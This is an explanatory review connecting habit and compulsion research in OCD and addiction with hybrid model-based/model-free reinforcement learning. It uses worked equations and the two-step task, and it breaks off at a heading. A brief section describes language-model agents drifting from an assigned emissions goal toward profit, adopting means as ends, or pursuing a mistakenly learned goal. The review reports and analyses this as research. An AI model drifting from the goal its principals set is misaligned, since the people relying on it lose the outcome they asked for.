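# Habit, compulsion and goal drift in partly model-free AI agents

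## Goals, habits and the question about AI agents

In psychology, a habit is an action that a cue triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action is one that an agent chooses because it expects an outcome it currently values. Psychologists use this distinction to explain why people keep doing things that no longer benefit them, especially in addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Computer scientists make a related distinction between programs that plan ahead and programs that repeat actions that earned reward before. Many AI systems do some of both, which raises the same question of whether their behaviour changes when their goal does.

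A computer game shows the problem on a small scale. Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, trained 21 patients with OCD and 30 people without it to open boxes on a screen. The fruit pictured on the door indicated which of two keys to press, and the correct key revealed another fruit inside and earned points. Before each block of test trials, the players saw the six prize fruits with two crossed out, and pressing a key for a crossed-out fruit now lost them a point. Each box appeared for one second, and the players saw no score until the end. Among the 20 people from each group who took this test, the patients pressed on 64% of the trials where they should have held back, compared with 40% for those without OCD.

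The patients had learned the keys about as well as the comparison group, and the groups did not differ in how often they pressed for fruits that kept their value. Healthy people also slipped often, so the groups differed only in degree. Medication is a confound, since 19 of the 21 patients were taking psychiatric drugs and nobody in the comparison group was. Still, patients with worse symptoms adjusted their pressing less to the value of the fruit (a correlation of −0.56 between severity and adjustment).

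### Two tests for a habit

You cannot usually tell a habit from a goal-directed action by watching it. Someone may wash their hands before cooking to avoid contaminating the food. After enough repetitions, being in the kitchen can trigger the washing, even when the person only came in for the keys. To tell the two apart, psychologists change something about the outcome and see whether the action changes too.

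In outcome devaluation, experimenters change what the outcome is worth. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) describes the usual animal procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that presses to get the food should press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on.

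Withholding the food during the test matters because, if the lever still delivered pellets, a rat with a habit would get the disgusting food after each press and could learn to stop. Its behaviour would soon resemble that of a goal-directed rat. Without that feedback, the rat has to combine two facts: the lever yields pellets, and pellets are now bad.

Contingency degradation breaks the link between action and outcome while leaving the food as attractive as before. Pellets start to arrive whether or not the rat presses, so pressing gains it little or nothing. A rat that keeps pressing at the old rate counts as habitual. People with OCD adjust poorly to this change as well, even though, according to *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, they report noticing that their actions matter less.

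Both tests treat behavior as a habit when an animal fails to adjust it. This is a weakness, because an animal can fail to adjust for other reasons. The rat may never have learned which lever gave which food, or may not dislike the pellets as much as the experimenter supposes.

### Model-based and model-free control

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, has a more exact vocabulary. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as an internal estimate of which situation follows from each action and how much reward each situation brings. Model-based control means choosing actions by using such a model to work out their consequences. Model-free control means choosing by stored values that past reward has raised or lowered, without predicting consequences.

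*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates the difference with the journey home from work. Suppose a driver can cross a bridge or take the ring road, and past trips have given the bridge a stored value of 8 and the ring road a stored value of 5. One afternoon the driver hears on the radio that the bridge has closed. A model-based driver removes the bridge from a mental map, recalculates the best route and takes the ring road that evening. A purely model-free driver has no map to correct, and the bridge still has the higher stored value, so this driver goes to the bridge, finds it shut and gets no reward.

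How long this goes on depends on the learning rule. For a choice with nothing further to come, the standard model-free update is

new value = old value + η × (reward − old value),

where η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. (When more steps follow, the rule also adds the discounted value of the best next action to the reward.) With η at 0.1 and a reward of 0, the bridge's value falls from 8 to 7.2, then to about 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.7. The driver needs five wasted trips before the ring road looks better.

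Looking up a stored number is fast and takes little effort, while planning is slower and takes more. It therefore makes sense for an agent to use both, even though relying on stored numbers seems a poor way to make decisions. A hybrid, or partly model-free, agent is one whose choices depend partly on stored numbers and partly on planning. Arbitration is the process that sets how much each counts at a given moment.

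### Why "model-free" does not mean "habit"

Many researchers use "habit" and "model-free control" interchangeably because a model-free value, like a habit, persists after its outcome is devalued. The stored value doesn't change until the agent acts and experiences the new outcome. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that on both accounts people respond to past rewards instead of current goals.

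Once feedback returns, a model-free value still tracks reward, though late, whereas a habit in the strict sense does not. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's *Habits without Values* presents a computational model of the older view, in which a habit grows because the agent keeps taking the action, whatever the outcome. For a driver with this kind of habit, the five wasted trips to the closed bridge would if anything make the habit stronger, because each is another repetition.

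In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated an agent with a goal-directed part and a habit part. It chose between action A, which paid off half the time, and action B, which never did. After 1,000 trials the odds swapped. The goal-directed part soon learned that B was better. The habit part kept favouring A until long after the swap, and shifted to B only after the agent had been choosing B consistently. Miller and colleagues conclude that model-free and model-based control are both ways of pursuing value, and that habit is not.

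Experiments with people give this view some support. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants chose an option independently of its reward, and in another task gave no reward for any choice. The more often people had chosen something in training, the stronger their habit at test. This kind of habit showed little relation to the measures that depend on value. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who had learned the correct response to each picture by trial and error. A fast working-memory process combined with a slow, habit-like one explained their learning better than standard reinforcement learning.

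That result covers one family of simple tasks and hardly rules out model-free learning elsewhere. Finding a lot of model-free control in someone does not by itself show a strong habit, and finding a lot of perseveration, the tendency to repeat recent choices regardless of reward, does not by itself show model-free control. Nebe and colleagues could not show that the various laboratory measures of habit agree with one another, so it matters which one a study used.

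### OCD, addiction and compulsivity

OCD involves obsessions, which are recurring and distressing thoughts, often about some threat, and compulsions, which are the repetitive acts that go with them, such as washing or checking. Patients commonly describe the acts as excessive and even senseless, yet cannot stop. Some go on washing after their skin has broken. Clinicians have traditionally held that the thought comes first and the act is an attempt to ward off the harm. Gillan and Robbins suggest instead that the act may be a habit, and the fear partly an explanation that the patient arrives at afterwards.

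Addiction is continued use of a drug despite the damage it does. In *Bad habits–good goals?*, Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) describe alcohol dependence as a systematic bias towards alcohol over healthier alternatives, and say it affects 2.6% of people aged 15 and over worldwide. According to one prominent theory, drug seeking begins as goal-directed behaviour and becomes a habit. The psychologist Lee Hogarth has argued instead that the problem is in the goal-directed behaviour, because the drug user values the drug too much.

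Compulsivity is the broader trait of repeating an action despite unwanted consequences, and researchers look for it across several diagnoses. Tests of habit make the outcome worthless, while tests of compulsivity add an unpleasant consequence, such as a foot shock or a bitter taste in the alcohol, and measure whether the animal continues. Giannone and colleagues report that studies have not found robust correlations between the two measures. Someone with strong habits may therefore still stop when an action has unpleasant consequences.

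### Drift, entrenchment and the wrong goal

Goal drift occurs when an AI agent's behaviour moves away, over time, from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study it in language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as running a search or buying a stock. In their simulation, an agent told to minimise a portfolio's carbon emissions receives emails from stakeholders who would prefer more profit. If the agent starts buying shares in profitable polluters, its behaviour has drifted, because nobody withdrew the original instruction.

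Entrenchment is behaviour that outlasts the goal it served and resists correction by ordinary feedback. Arike and colleagues include a set-up that comes close to this, in which the agent first pursues profit as a temporary step, then has to return to cutting emissions and sell the stocks it bought for profit. An agent that keeps those stocks meets the first half of the definition, but whether it meets the second half depends on how it responds when someone points out the mistake. AI safety researchers have a related worry called intrinsification, in which an agent adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end.

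Neither term fits an agent that learned the wrong goal in training. If every low-emission company in training was also small, an agent rewarded for cutting emissions might have learned to buy small companies instead, and nobody would notice until a large, low-emission company came on the market. Passing over that company would look like a lapse, although the agent had been pursuing the same unintended goal all along. Reminding it of its instructions might do nothing, because it never had the intended goal.

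### Which AI agents are partly model-free

The clearest cases are planners that use learned values or learned policies (rules for which action to take in which situation). Go programs, for example, search forward through possible moves, which is model-based, but there are far too many continuations to examine, so the programs use learned values to choose which ones to follow. If someone changed the rules for winning, the search could use the new rules immediately, but the learned values would reflect the old ones until further training corrected them.

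Language-model agents trained by reward are the other, less certain candidates. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how the developer scores the model's outputs and uses the scores to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may come only after a long series of actions in a software environment. This procedure doesn't require a model of the environment, so it is reasonable to call it model-free.

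But the label describes the training, and the trained agent may still plan. A network trained to earn reward on varied tasks could learn to predict consequences internally because doing so helps it earn more. Language models also learn a lot about how the world works from text before any reward training begins. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, showed signs of planning in a choice task presented in words. In a Go program, an engineer can switch off the search and see how the program plays using only its learned values. A language model has no obviously separate planning component to switch off, so researchers need experiments to determine whether a particular model is a hybrid.

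Feedback also works differently for these agents than for a rat, which keeps learning each time it presses a lever. Once training stops, the network's weights stay fixed, and a correction reaches the agent only as text in its current context. The correction is lost when a new conversation starts, unless the system saves a note of it.

### Three explanations for persistence

The patient who presses for a crossed-out cherry may have a strong habit or a weak model of consequences. With a strong habit, the picture on the door triggers the key press so strongly that knowing which fruit is behind it makes no difference. A patient with a weak model never properly learned which fruit lay behind which door, so they cannot use the cross on the cherry to decide whether to press. The patients did worse than the comparison group on a questionnaire about what each box contained, which fits a weak model.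 Gillan, Robbins and colleagues (2016), in *The role of habit in compulsivity*, accept that this kind of test alone cannot separate the two explanations.

The action may instead still serve a goal that the person values and the experimenter has overlooked. This is hard to believe when the outcome is cartoon cherries, but much easier when it is frightening. In a later experiment, patients learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then took the electrodes off one wrist. The patients went on responding to the warning for that wrist more than healthy people did. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that, when asked why, many gave reasons such as thinking they might still get a shock, although their own ratings showed that they expected none. Gillan and Robbins interpret such reasons as rationalisations. This is plausible,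 but it means trusting one thing the patients said over another, and a lingering doubt about the wires might make such an easy precaution worthwhile.

When a person or an AI agent continues an old behavior after the goal has changed, the cause could be a strong habit, a weak model of consequences, or a goal that the agent still values. Evidence can help distinguish these explanations because they make different predictions. Schulz and Scheuber expect a strong habit to appear only after long training and to leave knowledge of outcomes intact, whereas a weak model should cause trouble even after brief training, and the agent's knowledge of outcomes should be poor. An agent that still values the old outcome should look for another way to get it when someone blocks the usual one, but a habit gives it no reason to do so. The remedies also differ. Better information may fix a weak model, but it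 could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal.

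## How a hybrid learner can keep an outdated behaviour

The usual theory of a hybrid agent has one equation for learning stored values, one for combining them with planned values and one for choosing. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) uses all three to analyse human choices.

Learning depends on the prediction error, which is the difference between what the agent got and what it expected:

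prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next action − old value

new value = old value + η × prediction error

This is the rule from the bridge example with the later steps restored. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to more distant rewards, and η is again the learning rate. Once the prediction is right, the error is zero and the value stops changing.

The agent then combines each action's stored value with the value it works out by planning:

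hybrid value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The weight w runs from 0, where only stored values count, to 1, where only planning does.

The simplest agent is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest hybrid value. People are less consistent than that, so researchers usually assume a softmax rule, which only makes the better action more likely:

probability of A = e^(β × value of A) / (e^(β × value of A) + e^(β × value of B))

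With β at 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes nearly greedy.

### An action that stops paying

Suppose action A has always earned 1 point and action B has always earned 0.4, and the agent has learned both values well. Someone then tells the agent that A now earns nothing. The model-based value of A drops to 0 at once, but the stored value is still 1. If w is the weight on the model-based value, the hybrid value of A is w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1, or 1 − w, while B is still worth 0.4. A greedy agent therefore keeps choosing A whenever w is below 0.6, even though it has the information it needs to stop.

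With w at 0.3, A starts with a hybrid value of 0.70. If the learning rate is 0.1, each unrewarded try reduces the stored value by a tenth, and the hybrid value falls to 0.63, 0.57, 0.51, 0.46, 0.41 and then 0.37. The agent switches to B after the sixth try. A purely model-free agent would need nine tries. Lowering the learning rate delays the switch more than lowering w does. At a learning rate of 0.01, the agent with w at 0.3 would need 56 tries.

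These figures apply only if the agent finds out what each try earned. Without feedback, the stored value stays at 1, A stays at 0.70 and the agent never stops.

A softmax agent changes more gradually. With β at 5 and w at 0.3, it picks A 95% of the time before the news and 82% just after. This falls to 47% after six unrewarded tries and, after enough of them, to 12%, the same rate as a pure planner with that β.

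An agent with w above 0.6 drops A as soon as it gets the new information, but it then has no reason to try A again, so the stored value stays at 1. Planning hides the outdated value without correcting it, and if w later falls to 0.3, the agent goes back to A. This could easily happen to a person. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to hold two numbers in mind during some trials of a choice task, and on those trials they showed almost no sign of planning.

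An agent can also correct a stored value without acting. In Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent uses its model to imagine trying an action, then learns from the imagined result as if it were real. Six imagined tries of A would change its stored value as much as six real ones. Kool and colleagues report experiments suggesting that people do something similar. Participants first learned which of two actions was better, then separately learned that the situation this action led to was the worse one. They tended to change their preference, more so after a short rest and less so if they had been busy with another task while learning about the situations. So an agent keeps an outdated behaviour indefinitely only if it gets no feedback and doesn't rehearse the action using its model.

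### What sets the weight

So far w has been a fixed number. Theories of arbitration try to explain what sets it, and they differ on whether an agent will plan more once its old behaviour stops working.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain estimates each action's value in two ways, by planning and by looking up a stored value, and uses the less uncertain estimate. In the equation, this makes w either 0 or 1 for each action. Planning searches a tree of possible consequences, and each step of the search adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds almost none, but stored values take longer to learn because the effect of a reward spreads back through them one step at a time.

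Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food tray. Early in training, planning gave the more certain estimate. After many rewarded trials, the stored value of pressing became more certain than the planned one, and the rat went on pressing for food that had lost its value. It still used planning to decide whether to enter the tray, which is only one step from the food. It also kept using planning for pressing when there were two actions and two foods, since it then had less experience of each. Experimenters had found the same pattern in real rats.

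Relying on the more certain estimate works well as long as the world stays the same. But a rat that learns to dislike the pellets through illness, while away from the lever, gains no new experience of pressing. The illness therefore doesn't lower the stored value of pressing or make it less certain, so the more certain estimate is now wrong.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) combined the values from the model-based and model-free systems, giving more control to whichever had recently predicted more reliably. They added a bias towards model-free control because planning takes effort. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, which applies their model to pain, measures reliability from the model-free system's errors in predicting how good or bad the outcome will be and the model-based system's errors in predicting which situation comes next. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*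 uses the same approach to study how the balance between the systems goes wrong in OCD.

This kind of arbitration should shorten the lag. When A stops producing rewards, the model-free system makes repeated large errors and loses influence. Suppose the first three failures raise w from 0.3 to 0.5. The stored value is then 0.73 and the hybrid value 0.36, so the agent switches after three tries instead of six. Without feedback, though, there are no reward errors, so w doesn't change.

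Kool and colleagues argue that people also weigh the benefit of planning against the effort it takes. They used a version of the two-step task, a game with two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a second planet, and the points available on each planet drift over time. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair, earns a lot of points on the red planet, and is then offered the second pair. A planner picks the ship that goes to the red planet. A model-free learner has raised only the value of the ship it took, so it has learned nothing from that trip about the second pair.

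People planned more on trials where the points were worth five times as much. Higher stakes did not have this effect in an older version of the task, where planning earned no more than repeating what worked. Uncertainty and reliability can't explain this, because multiplying a reward does not make either the planning system or the model-free system more accurate.

If people had to plan to decide whether to plan, they would save no effort. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain learns from experience how much reward each kind of control has brought, and subtracts the effort it takes. This stored value can also go out of date, so an agent that gained nothing from planning while A was reliable may be slow to start planning when A fails.

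Held and colleagues tested whether people adjust w to the demands of a task without being told to. Their 140 students played the spaceship game for 125 trials. For one group, the pair of ships changed on 80% of trials, which makes planning useful. For the other, it repeated on 80%. Everyone then played 125 more trials in which the pair changed half the time. In this second phase, w averaged 0.79 in the group used to changes and 0.67 in the group used to repeats, a modest difference (d = 0.4, one-sided test).

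This is fairly weak evidence. Held and colleagues had also predicted a difference in how the two groups' choices followed recent rewards, but a direct analysis of the choices did not show it, so the result depends on the fitted model. If the result holds, people can learn to plan more. But Held and colleagues add, based on earlier work in their laboratory, that such settings change slowly and may be hard to unlearn. Someone who has spent years in a place where planning made no difference might keep a low w after moving somewhere it does.

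For a sense of scale, the average student in either group would have dropped A at once. At least a quarter of the group used to repeats had a w of 0.55 or below, and they would have kept choosing it for a while. (A person's weight in one task may not carry over to another.)

All of this assumes that the agent simply adds the two systems' values together. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, tested that assumption in four datasets with 553 people. Model-based control was weaker the further apart the two values were, although people also became more cautious. Lei and Solway had expected people to plan more when the values were very different. In the example, the news about A makes the difference between the two values as large as possible, so w might fall just when the agent most needs to plan. However, the datasets did not include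 a sudden devaluation, and Lei and Solway could not fully separate disagreement between the systems from a difference in value within each one.

### Planning for an outdated goal

Instead of adding two values together, many hybrid programs plan a few steps ahead and use a stored value for everything beyond that point. Kool and colleagues describe evidence that people do this too. In a three-step task, participants planned for the second step but relied on stored values for the third, and under time pressure they stopped planning. An agent of this kind responds immediately to a change within its planning range. If the change lies further ahead, the agent still relies on an outdated stored value, so it plans towards an outcome that is no longer there.

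People may also pick their goals by stored value and then plan how to reach them. A journalist knows from experience that getting interviews is worthwhile, and only has to work out how to get today's. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested this idea with a task in which people aimed for one place and occasionally landed somewhere else. When people were rewarded after landing in the wrong place, they became more likely to choose other actions that led to the place they had aimed for. The reward seems to have raised the value of the goal, even though the goal had nothing to do with the reward.

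An agent with a habit of *choosing* food as its goal would competently plan a new route to the food if the usual one were blocked. This makes it harder to tell a habit from a goal by checking whether the agent looks for another route. The agent would look like one that still wants the food, although more experience of the food's new value might be enough to change its behaviour.

What an agent stores also affects which changes it is slow to adapt to. Carvalho and colleagues discuss the successor representation, a method in which the agent stores how often each situation is likely to follow from the present one, and keeps the rewards separately. If someone tells such an agent that A's outcome is now worthless, it can adjust immediately. But if A starts leading somewhere else, the stored predictions are wrong and the agent has to relearn them. It could therefore pass an outcome devaluation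 test and still drive to the closed bridge.

### Habits that ignore reward

In every case so far, the agent's stored value eventually falls if A keeps earning nothing. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's *Habits without Values* (2019) drops this assumption. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the same learning rule. When the agent takes an action, its habit strength moves towards 1:

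new strength = old strength + η × (1 − old strength)

When the agent passes an action over, its strength moves towards 0:

new strength = old strength − η × old strength

Neither equation contains a reward. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explained that if habits did depend on value, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change them.

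The worked example shows the difference if habit strength replaces the model-free value, although Miller and colleagues' own model combines the two parts in a more complicated way. After long training, A has a strength of 1 and B has 0. With w at 0.3, A gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 from habit and nothing from planning, while B gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from planning and nothing from habit. The agent takes A, earns nothing, and the strength of A stays at 1. The same thing happens on every later try, even though the agent gets full feedback. To switch to B, the agent would need a w of 0.71 instead of 0.6.

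Randomness in choice can help the agent lose an outdated habit if there is enough of it. With β at 5 and a habit that changes slowly, the agent settles into choosing A about 90% of the time. If it had started with a strong habit of choosing B, it would settle into choosing A only about 2% of the time. The goals and payoffs are the same in both cases, so only the agent's history explains the difference. With β at 2, choices are more random, and the agent tries B often enough to weaken the old habit. It then ends up choosing A about a third of the time, whatever habit it started with.

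Forcing the agent to choose B works better than letting A fail. With a learning rate of 0.1, six forced choices of B weaken the habit for A and strengthen the habit for B enough that the agent then keeps choosing B unprompted. Habits may change much more slowly, though. Zhang and colleagues note that Miller and colleagues used rates such as 0.001, and at 0.001 the switch would take 535 forced choices.

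An agent can sometimes overcome a habit of this kind. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of swapped payoffs, planning was strong enough to change the habit eventually. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when they reversed which response earned points. Their simulated agents took over 100 trials to adapt with habit learning switched on, and about 30 with it switched off. Repetition-based habits cause a long delay if planning has enough influence to start the new behaviour; otherwise, the old behaviour becomes entrenched.

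In Zhang and colleagues' model, preference for each action builds up until one action reaches a threshold and is chosen. Habit gives an action a head start, and considering its outcomes adds the remaining preference. An action with the strongest possible habit starts at about the threshold, which leaves almost no time for its outcome to affect the choice. After 40 training trials, the simulated rats had habit strengths of just under 0.75 and responded far less once the food lost its value. After 240 trials, the strengths were close to 1, and devaluing the food made much less difference.

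The model also reproduces the finding that rats with two levers and two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. Daw and colleagues attribute this to the rat having less experience of each action, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to competition, because every press of one lever weakens the habit for the other and keeps both habits at a strength of about 0.5. Since both theories fit the result, we can't use it to determine whether habits store value.

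Other evidence favours repetition, though most of it is indirect. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Nebe and colleagues, who found that choice frequency alone can strengthen a habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* compared computational models of people's choices and found that habit strength depended on the number of past repetitions. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* similarly reports a bias towards repetition, which reduced the influence of goals as people repeated their behaviour.

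*Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies outside the laboratory that used motion sensors on the toothbrushes of people who were trying to brush twice a day. Habit strength calculated from past brushing predicted future brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits and, in the larger study, better than a simple count of past brushing. But these people wanted to brush their teeth, so the result can't show that repetition would keep them brushing after they stopped wanting to.

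### A prediction error that never goes away

Drugs might prevent correction in another way. Dopamine neurons in the brain behave much as though they were signalling prediction errors. They fire when a reward is unexpected, and once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, however well the person saw them coming. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that a drug therefore produces a positive prediction error every time someone takes it. His rule amounts to this:

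prediction error = the larger of (ordinary prediction error + D) and D

Here D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine. The error is always at least D, so the stored value rises with every use.

Suppose A is taking a drug that the person now considers worthless. Its stored value is 1, D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The ordinary error is −1. Adding D gives −0.5, which is less than D, so the rule uses D and the stored value rises to 1.05. After 20 uses the stored value is 2, and a greedy agent needs a w above 0.8 to choose B. After 60 uses it is 4, and the agent needs a w above 0.9. Each use makes it harder to stop because it raises the stored value, however negative the ordinary error is.

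The minimum prediction error causes this. If the drug instead added 0.5 to every prediction error, the stored value would fall towards 0.5, and an agent with w at 0.3 would give up after 19 uses. A drug that is merely very rewarding only lengthens the lag, because the agent can learn to predict even a large reward.

Psychologists can test for the minimum with a procedure called blocking. An animal first learns that a tone predicts a reward. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same reward. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that all the cues present share a single prediction. Because the tone already predicts the reward, no error remains, and the animal should learn little about the light. If the reward were a drug that always produced a positive error, the animal would learn about the light anyway, and blocking should fail.

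Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler ran this test with cocaine in rats in 2007 and found that blocking occurred. This is strong evidence against Redish's original rule, at least for cocaine under those conditions. A weaker version, in which drugs exaggerate the prediction error without making it permanent, could still be true.

The theory also has trouble explaining gambling. *Disordered gambling* points out that gambling should not be addictive if addiction depends on a chemical that acts directly on dopamine. The same article reports some evidence for the theory. In rats that gave themselves cocaine, dopamine responded to both the cue and the drug, whereas ordinary learning would leave only the response to the cue. Results in humans have been less clear. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* nevertheless calls the theory a leading hypothesis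 about why drug cues cause craving.

*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) presents a later model to explain why people take drugs they say they don't value. It divides decisions into levels, from abstract plans down to simple movements. In the model, drugs gradually build up a bias towards taking them at the lower levels, while their value at the abstract level stays low. This would explain why someone can sincerely want to quit and still fail. Like Redish's model, it relies on the drug's direct effect on dopamine, so it explains little about habits that form without drugs.

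### Actions that run as a block

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine have proposed that habits are sequences of actions that a person starts as a unit. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the example of tying shoelaces. You decide to tie your shoes, and the separate movements follow without further decisions. The whole sequence has a value and you can choose it by planning, but the steps inside it have no values of their own.

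A person running such a sequence doesn't respond to what happens along the way. A driver who has chosen "drive to work" may turn towards the closed bridge because that turn comes next, even after hearing about the closure on the radio. The mistake looks like model-free control but doesn't have to involve a stored value for the turn. It should also be short-lived, because the next time the driver plans how to get to work, they can take the closure into account and reject the whole sequence.

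An outdated step could last longer if the rest of the sequence still earns reward. Suppose a routine used to earn 3 points, including 1 from step A, and now earns 2 because A no longer earns anything. If the best alternative the agent considers earns 1.5, it will keep the routine and continue doing A. Replacing A with step B would raise the total to 2.4, but the agent has to evaluate the steps separately to discover this. The lost reward won't correct the behaviour unless it makes the whole routine worse than the alternatives the agent considers.

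Dezfouli and Balleine argued that action sequences could explain all the apparent evidence for model-free control in people. Morris and Cushman designed two experiments to distinguish the two explanations, and found that people chose some sequences by planning but also repeated single actions because those actions had earned reward.

### Lag or entrenchment

A low w alone does not entrench a behaviour. If the agent's model-free part stores values, and the agent keeps acting, getting feedback and learning, it eventually stops favouring an action that earns nothing. A low w, a slow learning rate and an arbitrator that relies on old successes all delay this, possibly for a long time, but they don't prevent it.

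An outdated behaviour becomes entrenched only if something stops the agent from learning from failure. A habit that strengthens with repetition has this effect if planning is too weak to start a different behaviour and the agent rarely tries one by chance. Redish's rule would prevent this learning even more thoroughly, but the cocaine experiment counts against the rule. An agent can also keep a useless step in a sequence of actions for as long as the whole sequence remains worth doing.

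For AI agents, the most important condition may be that learning stops after training. Like an agent that gets no feedback, a trained network can try an action a thousand times, earn nothing, and still have the same stored value for it. Whether it changes its behaviour then depends on how much weight it gives the information in its context relative to what it learned in training.

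## The two-step task and what it found in compulsive people

To estimate w in a person, researchers need a situation in which planning and stored values lead to different choices. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced one, now known as the two-step task. Much of the evidence that compulsive people plan less comes from this task or close variants of it.

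### How a trial works

The player first chooses between two options, A and B. In the original version these were Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to the players. The choice leads to one of two screens, say pink or blue. Option A leads to pink on 70% of trials and to blue on 30%, and option B does the reverse. These probabilities stay fixed throughout. Researchers call the 70% moves common transitions and the 30% moves rare transitions.

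On the second screen the player chooses between two more options and wins either a coin or nothing. Each of the four second-screen options has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%. The player has to keep learning because a screen that was worth reaching ten minutes ago may not be now. Daw and colleagues describe this as an extension of outcome devaluation, because the value of the first choice's outcome keeps changing. But the player gets feedback on every trial, unlike a rat in a devaluation test.

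After a common transition, both kinds of learner respond to the outcome in the same way. If A leads to pink and the trial is rewarded, a model-free learner raises the value of A, while a planner raises the value of pink, which A usually leads to. Both then favour A. If the trial isn't rewarded, both move towards B.

After a rare transition, they choose differently. Suppose the player chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner favours A again because choosing it led to a reward. A planner now values blue more, so it switches to B, which leads there more reliably. If blue had given no reward, the model-free learner would have become less likely to choose A, while the planner would have stayed with A because A usually avoids blue.

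### One rewarded rare trial in numbers

In this simplified example, each second-stage screen has a single value instead of one for each of its options. All values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. The player chooses A, lands on blue and wins a coin worth 1, so the value of blue rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Pink stays at 0.5.

The planner works out each first option from the screens it leads to:

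model-based value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

model-based value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-free learner ignores the transition and updates only the option it took. A rises to 0.60, and B stays at 0.50.

A hybrid agent mixes the two sets of values using w, as before. A is worth 0.53w + 0.60(1 − w), and B is worth 0.57w + 0.50(1 − w). The two are equal when w is about 0.71, so a greedy hybrid switches to B only if its w is higher. The threshold is high because the reward puts A ahead by 0.10 in the model-free values but puts B ahead by only 0.04 in the model-based ones.

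The table gives the same calculation for all four kinds of trial. The last column is for a hybrid with w = 0.39 that uses the softmax rule with β = 5.

| After choosing A | Model-based values of A and B | Model-free values of A and B | Chance that the hybrid repeats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.57 and 0.53 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 59% |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.53 and 0.57 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 56% |
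| Common transition, no reward | 0.43 and 0.47 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 41% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 44% |

The only sign of planning in the hybrid's choices is a gap of three percentage points between common and rare trials. A purely model-free agent would have no gap. The original experiment had 201 trials, which give each player only about 60 rare transitions, so chance has a large effect on any one person's score.

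### From choices to a score

Researchers score the task in two ways. The simpler one is a regression that uses the reward and transition on the previous trial to predict whether the player repeats that trial's first choice. It counts as model-free learning if reward makes repetition more likely whatever the transition, and as model-based learning if the effect of reward depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

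The comparison has to cover all four kinds of trial because people also tend to repeat their choices regardless of reward. The fuller scoring method fits the hybrid model to each person's whole sequence of choices and represents this perseveration as a bonus for the option chosen last time. The median bonus in the 2011 data was 0.11. In the worked trial, a bonus of that size would raise A from 0.53 to 0.64 for a pure planner, who would then repeat A and look model-free. But the bonus favours repetition after every kind of trial, so it largely cancels out when researchers compare one kind with another.

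The fitted model also estimates how strongly the final reward changes the model-free value of the first choice. The worked trial assumed full strength. With the median strength of 0.57 from the 2011 data, the model-free value of A would rise only to about 0.56, and the agent would switch at any w above about 0.59. A weaker effect of reward therefore makes a switch after a rewarded rare trial more likely, as planning does, so such a switch is not purely a sign of planning.

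### What healthy people did

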